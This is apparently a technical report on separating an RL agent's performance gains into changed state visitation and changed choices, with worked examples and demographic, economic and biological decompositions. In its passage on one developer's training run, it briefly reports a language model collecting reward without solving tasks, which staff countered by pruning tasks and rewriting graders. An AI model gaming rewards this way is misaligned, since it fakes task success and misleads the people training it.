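# Changed situations and changed choices: where the gains come from when an agent shapes its own training data

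## How an agent comes to make its own training data

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system called an agent acts, receives a numerical score, and changes its behaviour to raise that score. Its actions affect what happens next, so they also affect which experiences it learns from. When the score rises, the agent may have become better at handling the situations it meets, or it may have started to meet different ones.

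A surgeon's record has the same ambiguity. Suppose 98% of her easy patients and 90% of her hard ones survive, and she operates on equal numbers of each, so her overall survival rate is 94%. That rate can rise because she operates better, but it also rises, to 97.2%, if her skill with each group stays the same and nine in ten of her patients are now easy ones.

Surgeons do seem to feel this pull. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) discusses a survey of heart surgeons in New York, which publishes the results of coronary bypass operations. In the survey, 66% were less willing to take a high-risk bypass patient than an equally risky patient with a torn aorta, whose result would not be published. The survey covers only what surgeons said they would do, but several studies in the review found that high-risk patients had fewer operations to restore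 blood flow to the heart in states with mandatory reporting. Statisticians try to correct for the mix of patients, but no correction captures it completely.

### The basic terms

The standard definitions are in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. At each time step, the agent is in a state s, which is everything its next action depends on, and takes an action a. The environment, meaning everything outside the agent, returns a reward (a single number) and a new state. The resulting sequence S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂ and so on is called a trajectory. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Below, a "choice" means this probability at one state.

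The return is the total reward from some step onward, usually with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here γ, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1. The value of a state, v_π(s), is the return the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π. The value of an action, q_π(s, a), is the return it can expect if it starts in s, takes action a, and then follows π. The advantage of a, q_π(s, a) − v_π(s), is how much better a is than the policy's average in that state.

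The visitation distribution gives how often each state comes up when a given policy runs. *On the Global Optimum Convergence of Momentum-based Policy Gradient* (2021) has the usual discounted formula:

d_π(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(Sₜ = s | π)

The factor (1 − γ) only makes the frequencies add up to one. The corresponding distribution over state-action pairs is the occupancy measure, d_π(s) × π(a|s), where d_π(s) describes the situations the agent encounters and π(a|s) describes its choices in them.

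One of the textbook's examples, a robot that collects empty cans, shows how the two factors interact. The robot's battery is either high or low. Suppose it always searches when the battery is high, which finds two cans on average and drains the battery half the time. When the battery is low, it can wait for someone to bring a can (one can per step) or recharge (none). If it splits its low-battery steps evenly between waiting and recharging, it spends half its time in each state in the long run and collects 1.25 cans per step. If it always recharges, it collects nothing while low, but its average rises to 1.33 cans per step because it now spends two thirds of its time in the high state, where it behaves as before.

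The same terms carry over to a language model, which writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) spells out the mapping: the state is the prompt plus all the text so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old one with that token attached. The policy is the model's probability for each next token, so the probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is a product over its tokens:

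π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

A trajectory is then a full answer. Reward often arrives only once, at the end, for example when a program checks a mathematical result. With no discounting, the return equals that reward, and the value of a half-written answer is the chance that it will be correct if the model finishes it.

In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) get the visitation distribution by averaging over prompts and sampled answers. In the simplest version, each of the T positions in an answer gets weight 1/T. They use this distribution to separate two problems. The model may rarely reach a useful partial answer, or it may reach one and then give the right next token too little probability.

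Whether a model can change its own situation depends on what counts as one action. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier training from human preferences as a single-step problem, in which the whole answer is one action. The only state is then the prompt, which the model cannot change. If each token of the same answer counts as an action instead, the model passes through thousands of states that it helped to write. Both descriptions are legitimate, but "the situation changed" means something different in each. The rest of this report uses the token-level description and includes tool outputs in the state.

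### Fixed data and the on-policy loop

An agent can learn from data it didn't make. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) deals with agents that learn a policy from data collected earlier. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a language model to reproduce example answers, is similar because the examples stay the same as the model changes. On-policy learning instead uses data that the current policy has just produced.

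Zhao and colleagues warn against equating the distinction between on-policy and off-policy learning with the one between online and offline learning. Learning is online if the agent keeps interacting with its environment during training, and on-policy if it trains on trajectories from its current policy. A system that keeps collecting new data but also replays the attempts of its older versions is online and partly off-policy.

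One round of the on-policy loop, for a language model practising mathematics, goes like this:

1. The current model writes, say, eight answers to the same problem. Engineers call each one a rollout.
2. A checker gives the two correct answers a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0.
3. Training updates the model. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method that Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization*, the program subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. Each correct answer gets an estimated advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely, at the very prefixes where they occurred.
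4. The changed model writes the next answers. It reaches different prefixes, and those become the next training data.

At the fourth step, on-policy methods normally discard the old rollouts because data from the old policy would bias the estimate of how to improve the new one, as Corrado and Hanna (2023) explain in *On-Policy Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning Without On-Policy Sampling*. At the third step, if all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing from the problem. The usefulness of a problem therefore depends on how good the model already is.

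Luck also affects the data an agent collects. Corrado and Hanna imagine a state with two actions worth 20 and 15, each of which the policy takes half the time. Ten visits include four tries of the better action and six of the worse one. The totals are 80 and 90, so the update makes the better action less likely, and the next batch will probably contain even fewer tries of it. The example is a little unfair to current methods. Corrado and Hanna label the two numbers advantages, but true advantages average to zero over the policy's own choices. If the update first subtracts the state's average of 17.5, as GRPO roughly does, the same ten visits push the policy toward the better action.

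Large training runs are only approximately on-policy. Producing rollouts is slow. In one experiment in *PEARL* (2026), it took 81.8% of the running time even with four times as many processors as the training itself. Developers therefore produce rollouts and train the model at the same time. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a language model with more than 100 million rollouts over four weeks. The median rollout took about 12 minutes, and roughly one in fifty took over an hour. The developers replaced the model's weights during rollouts, so a single trajectory could come from several versions of the policy, and the average token was five versions old when training used it. In the controlled runs of *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026), allowing a larger lag between the policy that generated the data and the policy being trained slowed early learning.

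### Four degrees of influence over the data

How much of its data an agent can shape depends on the set-up. The influence is weakest when people fix the prompts and the agent only continues the text, but even then it is larger than it looks. Cai and colleagues compared the policy that wrote the answers with the one in training. The ratio between their probabilities for a single token stayed fairly stable along the answer, while the ratio for the whole preceding text drifted further from one at later positions. A small change to the model can therefore lead to quite different states late in a long answer. The agent still cannot change the prompts, so a model that is bad at geometry keeps getting the same number of geometry problems.

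A tool or a game gives the agent more influence over its training data, because part of the state now comes from outside the agent and depends on what it does. In the text environments of *EnvRL* (2026), the agent chooses each command based on the whole history of observations and actions. A search query determines which pages a model reads next, and a deleted file stays deleted for the rest of the episode. Training of this kind is now routine. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on another language model, lists more than 10,000 software-engineering environments, plus terminal work and web search. But an episode normally ends with a reset, and the developers still choose the next task.

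Some systems hand over that decision too. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) starts a proposer and a solver from the same base model and trains them in turn. The solver tries each proposed task eight times, and its success rate helps determine the proposer's reward. As the solver improves, old tasks become easy and the proposer moves on to longer ones. According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), R-Zero rewards its proposer for questions that leave the solver uncertain and penalises repetition, and Agent0 adds a reward for tool use. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik and Dolev, 2026) goes furthest, starting two models from random weights. One proposes small programs, and the other learns to predict their output. Neither trains on natural data, yet prediction of natural data improved steadily with the computing power used.

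When a model writes its own tasks, they reflect its habits. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) had several models write 1,000 queries each and measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of item a collection contains. Without starting examples, the models wrote clearly different sorts of query from one another, and the most varied set scored 12.0. Prompting that drew on a whole pool of existing instructions raised the score to as much as 29.1.

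In the last and strongest form of influence, the agent's behaviour affects the people or systems that supply its later inputs. Reflection AI's staff studied rollouts after every round of experiments. When the model found a way to collect reward without solving a task, they removed tasks that allowed this from the pool, and they rewrote the grading rules during the run as new tricks appeared. They also kept only tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the model. The model's behaviour therefore changed its later data through the staff's reactions, and no reset undid the change. This can happen without the model aiming at anything. A model can influence its later data in a similar way when a company trains it on users' conversations, and the best-known case is recommender systems that change what their users like.

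### The score now and the learning later

Visiting other states changes the agent's score now and what it learns next. The surgeon who switches to easy patients gets a better survival rate this year even if she learns nothing more. She also gets less practice at hard operations, and in five years she may be worse at them. Leivaditis and colleagues report this worry about lost practice for trainees, whose supervisors may keep them away from difficult cases to protect published results.

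An agent's choices can affect its score and its learning separately. A language model with fixed weights can still score better by steering into easier states, but it learns nothing from doing so. Corrado and Hanna use a separate policy to gather the data. If that policy has tried one action four times and the other five in its first nine visits to a state, it takes the less-tried action on the tenth. This changes the data that the policy they are training learns from, while leaving that policy and its score as they were.

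They can also conflict. In the self-play systems that Yu and colleagues discuss, the proposer tends to drift towards tasks the solver has already mastered. The pass rate is then high, but the solver improves less and less.

The effect of the states' source on learning is harder to determine. Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, ran a small test with a model that solved 44.8% of a set of school mathematics problems. Heavy fine-tuning on fixed examples damaged the model, lowering its score to 42.0%. Nie then used the damaged model as a teacher. A student model wrote partial answers, the teacher continued them, and the student learned from the continuations. The student scored 46.6%, higher than the damaged model that was its only teacher.

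Nie's explanation is that the teacher's local advice was still sound and that its trouble lay partly in the states it reached. That may be right, but on two tests of other abilities the student scored between the teacher and the original model, which would also happen if it had simply absorbed less of the damage. When the teacher supplied only its probabilities for the next token, the student fell to 4.0%, so its own states did not help without a good enough signal.

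An agent can also improve at kinds of tasks it hasn't practised. Reflection AI's model trained on no search or browsing tasks during the first 83% of its run, but its score on a web-browsing test rose from 50.1 at the 27% mark to 57.9 at the 83% mark. The states an agent visited are therefore an incomplete guide to what it has learned.

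## Splitting a gain into changed situations and changed choices

If we know how often the old and new policies visit each state, and how well each does there, we can split the gain exactly into a part from changed situations and a part from changed choices. Demographers worked out how to do this in the 1950s for differences between birth or death rates. But there are several exact ways to split the gain, and they give different answers.

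### Two rooms

An agent stands at an entrance and picks one of two rooms, an easy one or a hard one. Inside, one action works and the others fail, so its success rate in a room is the probability it gives to the working action there. Training changes both its picks and its success rates:

| | Visits to easy room | Visits to hard room | Success in easy room | Success in hard room | Total success |
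|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 20% | 80% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| New policy | 80% | 20% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.82 |

The total gain is 0.50. The situation effect is the gain from changing only the mix of rooms. With the new mix and its old success rates, the agent scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which is 0.36 more than before. The choice effect is the gain from changing only the success rates. With the old mix and the new success rates, the score is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58, or 0.26 more than before.

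The two effects add up to 0.62, which is 0.12 more than the total gain, so the interaction term is −0.12. It is negative because the agent improved most in the hard room, where it now seldom goes. The choice effect counts that improvement as if the agent still made 80% of its visits there.

For any number of states, write d₀(s) and d₁(s) for the share of visits that the old and the new policy pay to state s, and r₀(s) and r₁(s) for the average reward each collects per visit. A policy's score J is the sum of d(s) × r(s) over all states, and the gain is

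J₁ − J₀ = Σₛ [d₁(s) − d₀(s)] r₀(s) + Σₛ d₀(s) [r₁(s) − r₀(s)] + Σₛ [d₁(s) − d₀(s)] [r₁(s) − r₀(s)]

The three sums are the situation effect, the choice effect and the interaction term. Multiplying out the brackets leaves only d₁r₁ − d₀r₀, so the formula holds for any two policies. With the discounted visitation distribution, dividing every term by 1 − γ gives the gain in expected return. The second sum measures changed choices only if the environment has stayed the same. If someone makes the hard room easier, r rises there even though the agent acts as before.

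### Which change comes first

Making the two changes in sequence removes the interaction term, but the size of each effect then depends on the order. Changing the rooms first takes the score from 0.32 to 0.68 and then to 0.82, so the situation effect is 0.36 and the choice effect is 0.14. Changing the choices first takes it from 0.32 to 0.58 and then to 0.82, so the choice effect is 0.26 and the situation effect is 0.24. The new rooms account for 72% of the gain in the first order and 48% in the second, so the order also determines which effect is larger.

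A common way out is to average the two orders, which gives 0.30 for situations and 0.20 for choices. This is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that credits each member of a team with its average contribution over all the orders in which the team could have formed. Shorrocks (2013), in *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis*, built a general method for splitting measures of inequality on it. For two factors it amounts to averaging the weights:

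Situation effect = Σₛ [d₁(s) − d₀(s)] × [r₀(s) + r₁(s)] / 2

Choice effect = Σₛ [r₁(s) − r₀(s)] × [d₀(s) + d₁(s)] / 2

Each effect therefore includes half of the interaction term. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* that this decomposition is the only rule with all four of these properties: the parts add up to the whole, the order of the factors makes no difference, a factor that never changes the result is assigned nothing, and when outcomes are added together, each factor's part of the total is the sum of its parts of the separate outcomes.

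This is less decisive than it sounds, because the second property assumes that neither change should come first, and someone with a definite question may reject that assumption. The average doesn't answer some questions a developer might have. A developer considering whether to send the old agent to easier rooms, without further training, needs the 0.36. If the agent will have to keep working in the old mix of rooms, the relevant number is the 0.26 that better choices add there.

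Keeping the interaction term avoids choosing an order, but we still have to choose a starting point. If we start from the new policy and work backwards, undoing the change of rooms removes 0.24 of the gain and undoing the change of choices removes 0.14. These add up to 0.38, so the remainder is now +0.12. The two improvements seem to overlap when measured from the old policy, but each seems small when measured from the new one because the other is already in place.

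The remainder, or interaction term, can be the whole gain. Suppose an agent learns to enter the room with the safe and also learns the combination. Neither is worth anything alone, so both separate effects are zero. Averaging assigns half the gain to each, which gives the correct total but hides the fact that the agent needed both.

All these conventions use the same four scores: 0.32, 0.68, 0.58 and 0.82. Those scores are facts about the two policies when the rooms are treated as states. The conventions differ only in how they combine the scores, so a researcher who publishes all four lets readers calculate whichever split they need.

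Intermediate versions of the agent help further because they show the order in which its situations and choices changed. Vaupel and Canudas-Romo, in *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components*, prove a formula for splitting the rate at which a population average is changing at a given moment. Over very short steps the interaction term becomes negligible, since it multiplies two small changes. If the agent's rooms and success rates both change linearly over ten equal steps, the ten interaction terms add up to only −0.012, and with ever finer steps the split approaches 0.30 for situations and 0.20 for choices. If the agent first learns to act and only then changes rooms, the steps add up to 0.24 for situations and 0.26 for choices. The split still depends on the path, but the path can now be looked up in the training records.

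### Birth rates, wages and genes

The formula comes from demography. Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published *Components of a Difference Between Two Rates* in 1955. Two towns can have different death rates because people of the same age die at different rates, or because one town has more old people. Kitagawa split such a difference into a part due to the rates within each group and a part due to the composition of the population. *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2023) sets out her formulas. One version has two components with averaged weights, the same as the Shapley split above, and the other keeps an interaction term. Her method needs only the rate and size of each group, not data on individuals, so visit shares and success rates are enough for an agent.

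*Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* (Das Gupta, 1993), a handbook for the US Census Bureau, decomposes the fall in the American birth rate from 19.435 per thousand people in 1940 to 15.899 in 1988, a drop of 3.536. With 1940 as the baseline, lower birth rates within groups of the same age and sex account for 2.940 of the drop and the changed make-up of the population for 0.620, with an interaction of −0.024. With averaged weights, the two effects are 2.928 and 0.608.

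Das Gupta argues that there should be no interaction term, because it arises only from making 1940 the standard, and there is no particular reason to choose 1940. He cites Kitagawa's remark that "changes in rates and composition are seldom independent", which in her view made the average composition a logical choice of weights. A practical argument against interaction terms is that four factors already produce eleven of them. The choice of convention hardly affects the birth-rate example, where the interaction is under 1% of the total, but it matters more in the two-room example, where the interaction is 24% of the gain.

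Economists faced the same problem when studying pay. Oaxaca (1973), in *Male-Female Wage Differentials in Urban Labor Markets*, and Alan Blinder, in a separate article the same year, split the wage gap between two groups into a part due to differences in characteristics such as education and experience, and a part due to differences in what the labour market pays for those characteristics. Economists often take the second part as a measure of discrimination. The method uses linear regression, so it can handle characteristics that vary continuously. Oaxaca and Sierminska show that Kitagawa's split is the special case in which the outcome is yes or no and every characteristic is a category, as in the example of the two rooms.

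Researchers in this literature treat the choice of baseline as an assumption about the world. *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models* (Jann, 2008) explains that valuing the difference in education at men's rates of pay makes sense if the market underpays women and pays men correctly, while using women's rates makes sense if it overpays men and pays women correctly. Oaxaca called the choice between them an "index number problem". Others have proposed averaging the two sets of rates, or weighting them by the size of each group. Weighting by group size would be odd for agents, because the split would depend on how many attempts by each policy someone happened to record.

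Biologists have a version too, from Price (1970). A gene can become more common because its carriers leave more offspring, or because the offspring differ from their parents. Price's equation gives the change in average gene frequency as

ΔQ = Cov(z, q) / z̄ + Σᵢ zᵢ Δqᵢ / (N z̄)

Here zᵢ is the number of offspring of individual i, qᵢ is the frequency of the gene in that individual, Δqᵢ is the difference in that frequency between parent and offspring, N is the number of parents, and z̄ is the average of z. The covariance term measures selection, and the other term measures change within lines of descent.

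The Price equation can be applied to the rooms by treating each visit by the old policy as a parent and the success rate as the trait. The easy room's share of visits rises from 20% to 80%, so each old visit there has four "offspring", and each old visit to the hard room has a quarter of one. The covariance between offspring and success is 0.36. The second term weights the improvement in each room by its share of the new visits and comes to 0.14. The Price equation therefore corresponds to the situations-first order, because it weights changes within a type by the offspring. Price pointed out that the equation also applies outside genetics. If students with a higher IQ are more likely to finish a course, those who finish will have a higher average IQ than those who enrolled, even if nobody's IQ has changed.

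### How finely to draw the states

So far, each room has been one state. Now suppose the hard room has two corners, and the old agent's visits to the room are split evenly between them. It succeeds 40% of the time in the first corner and never in the second, which averages to the 0.2 in the table.

Suppose the agent changes only its choice in the hard room, where it now always goes to the first corner. Its success there doubles to 0.4, and its total score rises from 0.32 to 0.48. With rooms as states, the mix of states is the same as before and success in one of them has risen, so the whole gain of 0.16 is a choice effect. With corners as states, only the mix has changed and the success rates are the same, so the whole gain is a situation effect. The interaction term is zero in both cases, so averaging over orders can't resolve the disagreement between the two splits.

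The same thing could happen with the heart surgeon. If she starts picking the milder cases among her hard patients, a table with only two groups of patients will make her look more skilled than before.

In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) produced an example of this with census data. They trained a model on people in West Virginia to predict who has a job, leaving out education. The model was right 70% of the time there and 61% of the time in Maryland. When they split the drop, a substantial part appeared as a change in how people's characteristics relate to employment, but they had built the example so that a change in the mix of people caused this. People in Maryland tend to be more educated, and the model had no data on education. After they added it and retrained on West Virginia, the model was right 70% of the time in Maryland.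 Jann gives the same warning about wages, where the part that looks like discrimination also contains every difference that the data leave out.

In principle, the definition of a state determines how finely to divide situations. If the agent can tell which corner it is in, the corners are separate states and the gain of 0.16 is a situation effect. The division can stop at what the agent can distinguish, because its action probabilities can't differ between situations it can't tell apart.

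For a language model, that level is far too fine for sorting records. Two long answers to the same problem rarely stay identical for more than a few words, so almost every state would occur only once, under one policy. Researchers therefore have to group states, say by type of problem or by whether the code written so far runs, and any grouping can hide differences between the states within a group. They can check for this by dividing the groups further and repeating the calculation. If much of the choice effect moves to the situation effect, the first grouping was too coarse.

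When situations are grouped by features that a model has learned, a small situation effect may just mean that the grouping puts different situations together. Cai and colleagues compared two models that classify land use in satellite images, trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. The second model's training included a method that makes the features of old and new images hard to tell apart. As intended, less of its drop in accuracy came from a changed mix of features. But much more of the drop came from a changed relation between the features and the right answer, and the second model did no better on the new images than the first.

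### States that only one policy visits

Finer states cause another problem when the new policy never visits some of them. Suppose it always uses the first corner when it enters the hard room, and succeeds there half the time. All the figures in the original table still hold. With corners as states, the situations-first split is easy to calculate and gives 0.40 for situations and 0.10 for choices. But the choices-first split requires the new policy's success rate in the second corner, and the new policy never goes there.

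If the missing rate is x, the choice effect is 0.06 + 0.4x. Since x could be anything from 0 to 1, the choice effect is between 0.06 and 0.46, out of a total gain of 0.50. The Shapley average uses both orders, so it is uncertain too, with a choice effect between 0.08 and 0.28. If the new policy had found a corner that the old one never used, the old policy's rate there would be missing, and the situations-first split would fail instead.

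The records don't include x, but the agent does have action probabilities for the second corner, so someone could put the agent there and watch what it does, as swap experiments do. Anyone who has only the records must guess x or leave the second corner out of the comparison.

Cai and colleagues leave such states out of the comparison. Their work is about prediction models, where the model stays fixed and the world changes, but the algebra carries over with states in place of a person's characteristics. They compare the two sides only on a shared distribution, S, which covers just the states that both visit. The gain then has three parts:

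1. The change in the old policy's average reward when the mix of states goes from its own visits to S.
2. The average difference between the new and the old policy's reward over S.
3. The change in the new policy's average reward when the mix goes from S to its own visits.

The first and last parts are situation effects, and the middle one is the choice effect. Computing them never requires a policy's reward in a state it never visits. The preferred S gives each state a weight proportional to d₀(s) d₁(s) / [d₀(s) + d₁(s)], which is large only if both policies visit the state often. In the example, this puts 6/11 of the weight on the easy room, 5/11 on the first corner and nothing on the second. The three parts are about 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10.

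When there are many kinds of state, nobody can estimate all these frequencies directly. The paper's method trains a classifier to predict which of the two sets of records a state came from. The shared states are those the classifier can't confidently assign to either set, and its probabilities give the weights.

The formula for S is again a convention. Cai and colleagues list other formulas, such as taking the smaller of the two frequencies, and found that their conclusions changed little with the formula used. They also say that the border between the two situation terms can be somewhat arbitrary. In the example, taking the smaller frequency changes those terms to 0.28 and 0.12. The choice effect stays at 0.10, but only because the agent improved by the same amount in the easy room and the first corner.

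The distinction between the two situation terms can still be useful. In another test on the census data, Cai and colleagues trained the employment model only on people aged 25 or under, then applied it to everyone. Most of the loss fell under the third part, which covers cases that are rare or absent in training, and training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data included older people but overrepresented young people, the first part was larger, and reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

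For an agent, this solution leaves out any change in its choices in states it no longer visits. The choice effect is 0.10 whether the new policy has become excellent in the second corner or has forgotten how to act there. If two policies share no states, S doesn't exist and records can't separate the two effects.

### Effects and causes

Das Gupta warns that the effects in a decomposition need not be causes, and that hidden forces may lie behind the factors. For instance, the situation effect is the same whether the agent picked the easier room or someone sent it there. In Reflection AI's training run, changes to the task pool by the staff and by the model itself would both have altered the mix of states.

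A company monitoring a prediction model faces a similar ambiguity when it notices that the model's inputs have shifted. The population may have changed, or the software that prepares the data may have developed a fault. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, simulated such faults in real datasets. Separating the two sources generally gave better estimates of how well the model was performing and how much a repair would help. But separating them requires knowing which mechanism changed, which can't be determined from the shift alone.

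The can-collecting robot's average rose when it switched to always recharging at low battery, but the formula gives a choice effect of −0.25 cans per step if choices come first and −0.17 if situations come first. The situation effect is positive and slightly larger in size in both orders. So the robot seems to have gained from better situations in spite of worse choices, although its choice at low battery is the only thing it changed.

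The arithmetic is right, but the formula credits each state only with the reward collected there, so recharging gets no credit for its later benefit. The performance difference lemma, an identity that values each action by what follows from it, assigns the whole gain to the decision to recharge.

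## Why a changed situation is also an earlier changed choice

The robot changed a single habit, and that changed its mix of situations. This suggests an objection to splitting a gain at all. In a fixed environment, how often an agent meets each state depends on where it starts, how the environment responds to its actions, and its policy. Training changes only the policy. So if the agent meets different states than before, it must have acted differently in some earlier state, and the situation effect is really a choice effect that shows up later.

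The objection is right about causes, and a short identity turns it into arithmetic.

### The performance difference lemma

Kakade and Langford (2002) proved the identity in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, although *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) also credits Howard (1960). The identity compares an old policy π₀, with expected return J₀, to a new policy π₁, with expected return J₁. The old policy's advantages are adv₀(s, a) = q₀(s, a) − v₀(s).

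To derive it, let the new policy run, and at each step note v₀(Sₜ), the return the old policy could expect from the current state. One step later the agent has a reward Rₜ₊₁ and is in a state worth v₀(Sₜ₊₁) to the old policy. The difference

Rₜ₊₁ + γv₀(Sₜ₊₁) − v₀(Sₜ)

is, on average, the advantage of the action it took. Now add up these differences over the whole run, multiplying the one at step t by γᵗ. Each later v₀ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they all cancel. That leaves the new policy's return minus v₀(S₀), which is what the old policy would have expected from the same start. Averaging over many runs gives

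J₁ − J₀ = 1/(1 − γ) × Σₛ d₁(s) Σₐ π₁(a|s) adv₀(s, a)

The gain is therefore the sum of the old policy's advantages over the states and actions of the new policy.

The same identity holds for the can-collecting robot's average per step, without the factor 1/(1 − γ). Under the old policy, a high battery is worth 1.5 cans more than a low one. Recharging gives up the one can that waiting would bring, so it is 0.5 cans better than waiting and 0.25 cans better than the old policy of choosing each half the time. Under the new policy, the battery is low a third of the time, so the average gain is 0.25/3 ≈ 0.083 cans per step, which equals the rise from 1.25 to 1.33.

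The two-room task has two steps and no discounting, so the advantages at the two steps add up. *Note on Performance Difference Lemma* (Sun, 2021) includes this version of the lemma as an exercise. At the entrance, the old policy's expected score is 0.32. Entering the easy room therefore has an advantage of 0.8 − 0.32 = 0.48, and entering the hard room has an advantage of 0.2 − 0.32 = −0.12. The new policy enters the easy room 80% of the time and the hard room 20% of the time, so its average advantage at the entrance is 0.36. Inside a room, the average advantage is the rise in the success rate.

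| | New policy's average advantage | New policy's visits | Contribution to the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrance | 0.36 | 100% | 0.36 |
| Easy room | 0.10 | 80% | 0.08 |
| Hard room | 0.30 | 20% | 0.06 |

The whole gain of 0.50 now belongs to choices, with 0.36 arising at the choice of room and 0.14 inside the rooms.

These are the numbers from the situations-first split. In *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*, Achiam (2016) derives a reversed form of the lemma that sums the new policy's advantages over the old policy's states and actions. This form puts 0.24 at the entrance and 0.26 inside the rooms, as in the choices-first split. So we can use the lemma to answer the question about causes, but the numbers still depend on the order of the split.

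### Drawing the boundary

The 0.36 is the same quantity as the old situation effect. To recover a situation effect from the lemma, someone has to specify which choices select situations and which the agent makes within them. In this example, the obvious place to separate them is the door of the room.

Whether a gain counts as a choice effect or a situation effect can depend on how states are defined. When the agent learned to go straight to the better corner of the hard room, the gain of 0.16 counted as a choice effect if the states were rooms and as a situation effect if they were corners. By the lemma, the gain comes from the choice of corner either way. The difference is whether choosing a corner counts as selecting a situation, and no calculation can settle that.

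*Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that can change its choices only in a stated set of states and keeps its old choices everywhere else. The paper proves that finding the best policy under this restriction is equivalent to solving a smaller decision problem in which the frozen choices are part of the environment. If we freeze the choice of room, the environment sends the agent to the hard room 80% of the time, and the agent can gain at most 0.68 by acting perfectly in both rooms. If we freeze its behaviour inside the rooms, the rooms have fixed values of 0.8 and 0.2, and the agent can gain at most 0.48 by always choosing the better one.

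Each token a language model generates is both a choice based on the text so far and part of the situation for the next choice. A researcher could count the search queries as part of the situation and the final answer as the choice, or draw the boundary between a plan and its execution. Both boundaries are reasonable, but they can give different splits between situation and choice effects from the same records, so a reported situation effect means little unless the researcher also reports the boundary.

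The objection also assumes that nobody else changes the agent's situations. Suppose developers change the mix of starting states from μ₀ to μ₁. The derivation above then leaves an extra term:

Σₛ [μ₁(s) − μ₀(s)] v₀(s)

If the developers place the agent directly in a room, and raise how often they choose the easy room from 20% to 80%, the extra term is 0.36 and none of it comes from the agent's choices. Some cases are less clear. For example, Reflection AI's staff removed tasks after seeing how the model exploited them. The new mix of tasks is partly a result of the model's earlier choices if we treat the staff as part of the environment, but it belongs in the extra term if we treat them as outsiders.

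### Why the order stops mattering for small steps

The lemma weights each advantage by the new policy's visits, but the data available during training come from the old policy. For very small updates, though, the old policy's visits are enough.

This follows from the policy gradient theorem, which Sutton, McAllester and colleagues proved in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*. Let θ be one of the adjustable numbers in the policy, such as a weight in a neural network. The theorem gives the rate at which the expected return changes with θ:

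∂J/∂θ = 1/(1 − γ) × Σₛ d₀(s) Σₐ [∂π(a|s)/∂θ] q₀(s, a)

Here d₀ and q₀ are the current policy's visitation distribution and action values. The formula contains the derivative of the action probabilities but no derivative of d. As Sutton and colleagues put it, "the effect of policy changes on the distribution of states does not appear".

The theorem accounts for changed situations through q₀, which includes everything that follows from an action. A small change to the policy affects a state's value in two ways: it changes the action probabilities there and the values of the states that come next. The environment's responses are fixed, so the change in each later state's value has the same two parts. Repeatedly substituting these parts leaves only changes in action probabilities, one for each state the current policy reaches, weighted by how often it gets there and multiplied by q₀. At the entrance,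 q₀ is 0.8 for the easy room and 0.2 for the hard one, so following the gradient makes the agent more likely to choose the easy room because of what it can do once inside.

The two-room example shows how the order drops out. Suppose an update moves the agent only a fraction e of the way from the old policy to the new one. It picks the easy room with probability 0.2 + 0.6e, and its success rates are 0.8 + 0.1e in the easy room and 0.2 + 0.3e in the hard one. Multiplying out, the gain is

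0.36e + 0.26e − 0.12e²

The first term comes from the change of rooms, the second from the change of actions inside them, and the third from the interaction between the two. At e = 0.1, the total gain is 0.0608. The change of rooms accounts for 59% of that gain if it is counted first and 57% if it is counted second, compared with 72% and 48% for the full step. As e shrinks, the squared interaction term vanishes faster than the others, and both shares approach 58%. The boundary between situations and choices still matters at any step size, because the 0.36e term belongs to situations only if picking a room counts as selecting a situation.

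### Predicting a gain from the old states

Real updates have a definite size, so training methods need a way to judge a new policy before it has collected any data. The usual solution is a substitute objective, which applies the lemma with the old visits in place of the new ones:

L(π₁) = J₀ + 1/(1 − γ) × Σₛ d₀(s) Σₐ π₁(a|s) adv₀(s, a)

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) point out in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* that L matches the true return in both value and slope at the old policy. L is also easy to estimate, because the old policy has already visited the relevant states and training can reweight each recorded action by the ratio π₁(a|s)/π₀(a|s).

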